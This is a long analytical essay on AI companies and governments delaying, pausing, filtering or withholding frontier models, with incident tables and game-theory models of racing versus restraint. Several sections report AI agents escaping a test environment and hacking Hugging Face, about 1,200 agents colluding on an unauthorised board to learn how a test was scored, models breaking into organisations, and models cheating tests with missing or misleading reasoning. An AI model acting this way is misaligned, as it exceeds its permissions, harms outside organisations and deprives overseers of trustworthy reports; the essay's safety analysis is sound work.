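A government can accept the data centres that run banks, hospitals and finished AI models while refusing the largest projects for training new ones. It would keep most of the everyday benefit, because those services gain the most from being nearby. It could also buy enough chips to run models with published weights, which would protect it if a foreign supplier withdrew. Small sites can't replace the clusters that frontier training requires, as Mint notes, so this would not make the country a maker of frontier models.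 The country would also lose the investment that comes with the largest projects.

Refusing to host frontier training suits some countries much better than others. A rich country in a quiet region, with a protector it trusts, has little need of the leverage a training site would bring, and by refusing it avoids a small risk it couldn't otherwise control. Refusal would have helped the UAE less, since the enemy it actually faced was attacking for other reasons. Given the risk of sabotage, a country that does accept frontier training has reason to demand that the site be far from any city and have its own power supply, and that the company disclose what it is training. Companies may resist disclosure to protect their secrets, but a host that can't find out what is running on its territory can't judge how much danger it has accepted.

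## AI firms that stop, delay or withhold their own models

When a country turns away a training project, the project usually just moves elsewhere. A company that decides not to train a model has more effect because that model will never exist, although a rival may make a similar one. Companies can also stop partway through training, keep the finished model to themselves, or sell it but turn down particular customers.

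The later a company refuses, the more of the danger already exists. The table runs from the earliest refusal to the latest.

| What the company does | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't train the model | Anything that model could have done, in anyone's hands | The company's existing models and its rivals' new ones |
| Pauses training | Accidents during training, while the pause lasts | The weights saved so far, and the same accidents afterwards if nothing has changed |
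| Removes dangerous knowledge from the training data | Much of the help the model could give with that danger, even to a thief | Information that users supply or the model looks up, and dangers that come from general skill |
| Keeps the finished model internal | Misuse by customers | Accidents in testing and internal use, misuse by staff, theft |
| Limits who gets it | Misuse by the general public | Misuse or carelessness by those admitted, and intruders who get in through them |
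| Refuses certain uses or customers | The company's own part in those uses | Other suppliers, and users who hide what they are doing |

### Training later, or not at all

No leading AI company has permanently stopped training frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his company's reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026 that calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks a careful developer can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. His argument resembles the older chemist's advice to George, that a scrupulous person should take the job because a careless one would do it worse, although Amodei also hopes to change how others behave.

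However, Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The essay announced that pretraining would start in January 2027 instead of November. The delay is at least six weeks, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it could grow if safety and security work has not gone well enough by January. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company had decided that the next generation needed better security and better alignment than it could then offer. Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people intend it to do.

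Delaying a model reduces the danger only if the company uses the time to make the model safer. Anthropic, which has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, says it is doing so. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. It has begun to require restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and it is reviewing its training data while small-scale research continues.

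Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned putting off a new model's pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The blogger believes the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for the later stages in the meantime. If so, the delay would set Anthropic back very little and would barely count as a refusal.

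Anthropic has also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Security and safety researchers may use the model during the wait if the company has judged it safe to run internally. Amodei calls this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. That is a weakness, because some safety research, such as work on making a model follow instructions reliably, also makes the model more useful.

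### Pausing training

Pretraining is fairly passive. Reinforcement learning, the stage that follows, is more dangerous because the model learns by attempting tasks for rewards. An agent does this by operating software, sometimes with internet access, so an accident can happen during training, which a pause prevents.

The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some of their AI development in 2026. OpenAI gave the dates of its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, and Associated Press (2026) covered its second pause. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic described the pause more narrowly, as covering its higher-risk training environments.

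| Company and time | What led to the pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July, one involving Claude Mythos 5 | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
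| OpenAI, late September | An agent that reached a public chatbot, and agents that used government websites without permission | Training of its most capable models, and testing and running them with software tools | OpenAI had resumed training by late November |

OpenAI's August pause did not fix the problem. About three weeks after the largest run resumed, another agent got past its internet restrictions. The second pause covered internal use as well as training. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the company itself would decide when to resume.

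According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI plans to write something close to a safety case before training a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve each training run, colleagues would put their objections in writing, and staff could halt a run or return to an earlier version. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft. thezvi thinks even the full plan would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced system, but would be far better than current practice.

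All three approvers work for the company that wants the model. Newman, Raman and colleagues had already argued against this arrangement in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (June 2025). They want developers to set thresholds in advance, which are measurable points at which a model's help with, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons becomes intolerable. Governments, academics and civil society would help set and monitor them. The authors compare AI with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let a manufacturer judge its product's safety alone. A threshold set early is harder to move when a valuable model is nearly finished, but a company can still rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

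### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant facts. The facts remain in the weights, and someone who has the weights can undo the refusals with a modest amount of further training. Developers can also filter the training data before pretraining, removing documents about biological weapons, for instance, so that the model never learns from them.

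In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Some learned from ordinary data. For others, the researchers first screened every document for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training took. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but matched the ordinary models in unrelated subjects.

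The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for a company that publishes its weights, but it also makes stolen weights less dangerous.

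The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it along with the question, as a search tool would. Many current models routinely search the web, so filtering alone is a weaker safeguard for them than the headline results suggest. The models tested were also too small to show whether a filtered frontier model could work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it had kept.

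Later work has been more encouraging about the size of filtering's effect than about its precision. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic filtered training data on weapons of mass destruction and cut the model's above-chance score by about a third, a much smaller effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words instead of whole documents. This worked better, especially in larger models. The largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

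Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Specialised knowledge about pathogens makes up a small part of human writing, and most users never need it, although biologists who work on vaccines may. Hacking, however, draws on ordinary programming skill. Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, and that the ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Filtering out that ability would also remove much of what customers pay for. Filtering also does little to stop an agent from overstepping its instructions, because that fault lies in the model's behaviour and has little to do with the facts it knows.

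### Keeping a finished model inside the company

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes, says the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, including honesty about its actions, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

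Jain also said the model was less lazy than earlier ones, meaning that it gave up less easily when it hit an obstacle. She described a trade-off, because a model rewarded for finishing difficult tasks may learn to get round obstacles that people put there on purpose, such as a missing permission.

The refusal covered only one version of a model that OpenAI went on developing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of business. The refusal protected customers, but not people the model might affect while it was still inside OpenAI.

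The attack on Hugging Face shows how large that remaining risk can be. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

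METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. No customer had asked them to attack anyone. OpenAI hadn't released the models, so a decision not to release them would have made no difference.

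OpenAI was not the only company to have such accidents. KTVU lists several others from 2026, all of them during tests:

- Anthropic went back over 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations.
- Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords and in the others by using credentials it found in a public repository. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.
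- Meta's Muse reached the internet and hacked another company because of a mistake in how an outside testing firm had set up the exercise.

Attacks like the one on Hugging Face are probably most likely during cyber tests, since these require a model to break into things. But a developer can't responsibly skip the tests, because it needs them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's 14-day wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it bars a new model from research on more capable successors, and the OpenAI agents were taking a test.

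In November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their companies should ever release certain models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many colleagues no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

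The sources said that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at passing by cheating, which can include getting round safeguards. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said that in the newest internal models this text is sometimes missing or misleading about what the model is doing. If that is right, companies are becoming less able to tell whether a model is safe to use internally or to release.

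Mills cites anonymous sources and writes "many employees" rather than giving a number, so her article can't establish how common the view is. It is consistent with what the companies have disclosed about their own incidents.

One idea under discussion is to keep the most capable models permanently inside the companies and let others benefit through narrower products. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

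Anthropic's answer is right about containment, and the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for it. But it does not address the case made by employees who oppose release, because releasing a model adds the risk of misuse by millions of strangers to whatever the model might do in the laboratory. If a model is too dangerous to sell and not safe to keep, Anthropic's answer supports the employees who would stop training such models. Keeping models internal for good would also give a few companies tools that nobody else has. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open for more than 150 years. Outsiders would have little idea what else such models could do or what the companies were doing with them.

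### Limiting who gets a model

A company can release a model in stages or to selected users instead of keeping it internal or selling it to everyone. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-generating program, in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February it published only a small version, together with samples of the full model's output. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

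Two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI did. They said the computing cost about $50,000. This clear case of replacement limited what the last part of OpenAI's delay could achieve. Tech Trenches cites GPT-2 as the start of a habit in which companies describe their products as dangerous and ask for regulation. GPT-2 looks harmless now, but a company can't always know that beforehand, and a nine-month delay for a text generator with few uses probably did little harm.

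Claude Mythos Preview was a stronger case because Anthropic had already found software flaws with it. Amodei later wrote that the model had shown the potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. Giving it first to companies that could repair their own software works only while attackers lack a similar model, and only if the repairs reach the software's users. Tech Trenches reports that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held the model back from February to June.

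Although Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, an unauthorised group got access on the day the company announced it, according to the same blog post. Each added partner gives intruders another way in, through its own employees and suppliers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least cut off an intruder. Meta could not do that in 2023, when it sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted them online about a week later.

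Anthropic returned to this kind of restriction in the autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models, though it also noted recent updates to the Mythos and Fable lines. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company paused release because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Better classifiers can end this sort of refusal without any change to the model, though that would presumably not reassure employees who distrust the model's own behaviour.

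### Refusing uses and customers

A company that sells a model widely can still refuse particular uses and customers. According to CBS News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It also said it had disrupted an attempt by someone linked to Iran to get targeting recommendations for attacks on American naval forces. Since September 2025 its terms have barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based.

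Such rules depend on the company being able to see what its customers do. A biologist's question about a virus may look the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon, and a determined user can split a task into parts that look harmless. A customer can also go to another supplier, or run a model with published weights on its own computers, where no company can refuse a request.

Anthropic's most serious dispute over excluded uses was with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2025 the company signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,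 publicly refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

President Donald Trump told federal agencies the next day to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms connected with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went on, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

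Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because of reliability, which he offered to work with the department to improve. Better models could remove that part of his objection, but they would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance. The armed forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and neither exclusion was a refusal to work for them. Google, by contrast, had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier.

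OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, while accepting the department's wording about lawful purposes. The department therefore replaced Anthropic quickly, although the announcements did not show how far the two companies' limits differed. Under the source argument, Anthropic still avoided taking part in uses that it considered wrong. The dispute reverses the usual target argument, because the refusal brought on the retaliation.

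### The firm as a target for theft

A foreign government that wants a frontier model can try to steal the weights instead of training its own. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, identifies 38 distinct ways to do so, from hacking the servers to bribing or threatening staff. According to the study, no developer could yet protect its weights from the most capable states, and doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

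Anthropic uses restricted computers to guard against theft of its model weights. Mynavi News reports that the company is also replacing outside software with its own wherever it can, since each supplier's product is a possible route into its systems. Delaying a model's pretraining prevents theft of that model's weights because they don't exist yet, but the models the company has already trained remain exposed.

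Withholding a finished model from the public prevents distillation, in which a rival asks a model on sale millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival can learn a good deal this way without stealing the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale through fake accounts. But withholding a model also leaves theft as the only way to get it, so a government that wants it badly has more reason to try. A company that publicly says a model is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, also shows thieves which model is worth stealing.

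Holding less capable models should reduce the incentive to steal them, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could otherwise get. A company whose models were no better than those with published weights would have almost nothing worth stealing. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a thief's gain is the number of months it saves, a six-week delay during which Chinese developers keep working would remove between about a tenth and a quarter of that gain. The company would have to give up most of its lead before theft stopped being worthwhile.

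This treats the thief as a competitor trying to catch up. A government that wanted to use a model to break into its enemies' computers would care about what the model could do now, and might steal one only slightly better than its own.

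## What holding back costs, and whether rivals follow

A company that delays a model gives up part of its lead over rivals, and a state that refuses an ally's weapons may lose part of the ally's protection. New Zealand lost all of its American protection in the 1980s, at least formally.

### What New Zealand lost and kept

New Zealand, Australia and the United States had been allies since 1951 under the ANZUS treaty, which commits each of them to respond to an attack on another in the Pacific. In July 1984 New Zealanders elected David Lange's Labour Party, which had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The United States then asked to send the USS Buchanan, an oil-fired destroyer that could fire nuclear depth charges but probably carried none. The US Navy would not say whether the ship was carrying any, and Lange's government turned it away in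 early February 1985.

The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut the intelligence it gave New Zealand's armed forces. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend the country. New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in June 1987.

The harm fell mainly on New Zealand's armed forces, which lost training with the Americans, and its diplomats, who lost easy access to senior officials in Washington. New Zealand kept its alliance with Australia and its place in the network through which five English-speaking countries share intercepted communications. The United States imposed no trade sanctions, which would have hurt New Zealand, a farm exporter, far more than the cancelled exercises did.

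The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this choice in a 1984 article on alliances. A state can suffer abandonment, when its ally fails to help in a crisis, or entrapment, when the ally drags it into a war over interests it doesn't share. Steps that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. Lange's government thought relying on American nuclear weapons for protection might draw New Zealand into a nuclear war, and it accepted abandonment to avoid that.

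New Zealand could accept losing American protection over its nuclear ban because it is remote and no country was threatening to invade it. Norway had Soviet forces just across its border, so it had much more to fear from being abandoned by its allies. It chose a milder rule, trusting them not to bring nuclear weapons into port, and kept their protection.

Relations took about 25 years to recover. The conservative National Party, which had opposed the ban, accepted it before winning the 1990 election. In 1991 the United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, which ended much of the practical dispute, though New Zealand still barred nuclear-powered vessels. New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001, and the two governments signed partnership declarations in 2010 and 2012. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the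 first American warship to visit in more than thirty years. The prime minister, John Key, approved the visit after deciding for himself that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, as the 1987 law allows. The law still stands, and the United States has never formally restored its security guarantee.

Washington punished New Zealand partly to discourage other allies from copying it. Denmark came closest to doing so in April 1988, when a majority in its parliament voted to remind visiting warships of the Danish ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain protested, the prime minister called an election, and the next government settled on wording that its allies could accept.

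### How long a refusal keeps a capability out of the world

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into a capabilities index. In 2026 it reported that the lead on this index had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Models with published weights trailed the best models by about four months.

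As a rough estimate from these figures, if the company with the best model refuses to release it, there is about an even chance that a rival will offer something as capable within seven weeks. Within about four months, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability, which no company can withdraw. A refusal by a company that is not in the lead does not make such capabilities unavailable, because customers can already buy a better model elsewhere.

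In the earlier replacement example, where 100 units of harm built up evenly over 25 years, a seven-week delay prevents about half a unit and a four-month delay about 1.3. A delay does much more good if people use it to fix the weaknesses the model would expose. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for this reason.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The index measures general ability. A rival can match a model's overall score and still be much worse at finding software flaws or advising on pathogens, so a particular danger may stay out of reach for longer.
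- It counts models that outsiders can test, so it misses models that companies use only internally.
- The seven weeks come from a period when nearly everyone was racing. Rivals learn from whatever the leader releases, so they might take longer to catch up with a model that they had never seen.
- Seven weeks is a median. An unusually strong model may stay ahead for months, and strong models are the ones that companies have most reason to withhold.

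Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as the median time at the top. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it postpones the start of pretraining, and the company can make up some of the time before release. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admits smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay. Six weeks is also about a third of the four months by which published models trail the leading ones. On these figures, Anthropic could lose first place for a while, but the delay would hardly change when the public gets a given capability.

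### What restraint costs a company

Anthropic may have lost more through its earlier restraint. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that holding Mythos back probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In its share prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

Investors did not treat the November delay as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused. Anthropic had also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks earlier, so its customers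 had new products to buy.

A company already earning billions can gain from a pause if its rivals pause too. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic, which called in June for the world to have the option of slowing down. Anthropic would keep earning revenue while competitors stopped catching up. Outsiders therefore have reason to be suspicious, but the same self-interest makes market leaders' support for a common slowdown more believable.

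If the United States as a whole holds back, the usual fear is that China will keep going and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow. They train on the answers of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

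Suppose copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each new model's release by an extra six months. ChinaTalk argues that the gap might then hardly change, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The article expects limits on American companies' computing power to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. This reasoning is only as good as the estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on copying. It also applies only if the withheld models stay secret, and a longer delay gives thieves more time to steal them.

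### Two games

Two companies must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety. They differ only in what a company gets if it races while its rival holds back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
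| Company races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth $4p$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + p$. Holding back is therefore better when

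$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Both companies would rather hold back together than race together, and neither would race if it were sure the other would hold back. But a company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should still race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is worth $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$ and holding back is worth $4p$. Racing is worth more for every value of $p$, so each company should race even if it is certain that the other will hold back. Trust therefore can't solve the problem, and both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

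The two-thirds threshold depends on how badly a lone abstainer does. If ChinaTalk is right that restraint gives up less of a lead than people think, the lone abstainer's payoff in the stag hunt might be 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall to one half. Having more rivals makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint, and each rival independently holds back with 90% probability. With three rivals, the chance that all hold back is 73%, above the two-thirds threshold. With four, it is 66%, just below it.

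A conditional commitment removes the worst outcome, because the company can stop holding back when a rival races. In a stag hunt this may be enough, provided that everyone can see what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies must also face a penalty for racing. If a law cut the payoff for racing by 2 units, a lone racer would get 3 instead of 5 and would do better by holding back with its rival. Amodei similarly argues that only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

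Cooperation is also easier because companies deal with each other more than once. Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each responds to cheating by racing from then on. A company that cheats gains 1 unit in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round, so it does better to cooperate if the chance of another round is always above one third. This is one argument for short delays that companies can extend, since each risks little before it sees how the others respond. The reasoning fails if a company expects the race to end soon in permanent dominance, because the winner would face no later retaliation.

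### Which game the AI race resembles

People who disagree about restraint often disagree about what a developer would gain by racing while its rivals hold back. If the most advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control, that developer may be among the victims, and the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the others do. If a careful developer can control the AI, being first may bring enormous wealth and power, and the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do.

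RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains Anthropic's position with numbers. If things would go right 80% of the time with Anthropic in front and only 60% of the time with anyone else in front, stopping alone would be a bad bet. This is consistent with asking for rules that slow every company, including Anthropic. In the table, holding back alone is the worst outcome and holding back together is the best. The argument depends on the 20-point difference, and every developer is inclined to think itself the careful one.

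The prisoner's dilemma seems to better describe ordinary releases over a few months, because a company that sells a strong model while its rival waits wins customers and probably avoids disaster. Handing AI research over to AI looks more like a stag hunt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Amodei as calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". If the heads of the other leading companies truly believe this, none of them should want to do it first. Governments may see the game differently from companies, since a military that fears defeat values being first more than a business does.

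### Pacing without stopping

Amodei's answer is to slow down without stopping and to use Anthropic's example to pull others along, which he calls a race to the top. In his essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that Anthropic's example is more powerful when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

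In September, Dario Amodei set out a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI. The United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so Amodei wants Washington to waive its antitrust rules for this purpose, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

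In November he also proposed a federal law. It would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, compared with Anthropic's 14 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The government could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, considers this too little. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so domestic measures alone can't provide the time. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed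 and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

Lifland's plan starts with unilateral restraint and continues it only under certain conditions. It suits a stag hunt, in which a visible first move can make the other side confident enough to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would welcome the pause and keep going.

### Pachocki's common limit

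OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

OpenAI measured how well its models predicted a fixed sample of company code that they had not seen in training, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large jumps in hacking and mathematics. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, its systems began answering mathematical questions that had long been open. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would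 appear at which score.

Pachocki expects more surprises at around 0.7 and thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. He doubts that methods for monitoring models will improve as quickly. He proposes that developers promise not to pass a certain score until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

The perplexity score is also the proposal's weak point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes its publication but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit set in 2023 would have allowed all of it. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes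 their scores hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. His proposal did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since the published scores show competitors where it stands. On 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and those limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

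### A global prohibition

ControlAI wants governments worldwide to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and outcompete humanity. It opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, arguing that developers could build abroad or improve their methods. It cites an estimate that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. It also argues that a ban would weaken the country, because the same chips and models serve its armed forces, scientists and businesses.

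The group recommends agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. A government could then sign early without the risk of holding back alone, because it would have no obligations until enough others had signed. The drawback is that the agreement binds no one in the meantime, and any country whose membership is essential can delay it by not joining.

ControlAI does support unilateral bans on superintelligence itself, because it believes that nobody could control such a system and that a country that built one would be the first it threatened. On that view, refusing is in each country's interest whatever its rivals do, unlike in the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. Data centres and ordinary models, by contrast, are useful to whoever has them, so a country that gives them up alone loses those benefits.

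ControlAI proposes that a ban on superintelligence be enforced with monitoring, export controls and sanctions, and it says countries have a right to self-defence against any state that pursues superintelligence. A country that refused to join could therefore become a target because of its AI programme, even if it meant no harm.

### Critics who fear losing to China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose both agreements and unilateral restraint. They argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They compare this cheating to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted its armed forces after the First World War, and to the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. China is behind in the most capable models and in the chips to run them, so a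 slowdown that bound everyone equally would help it catch up.

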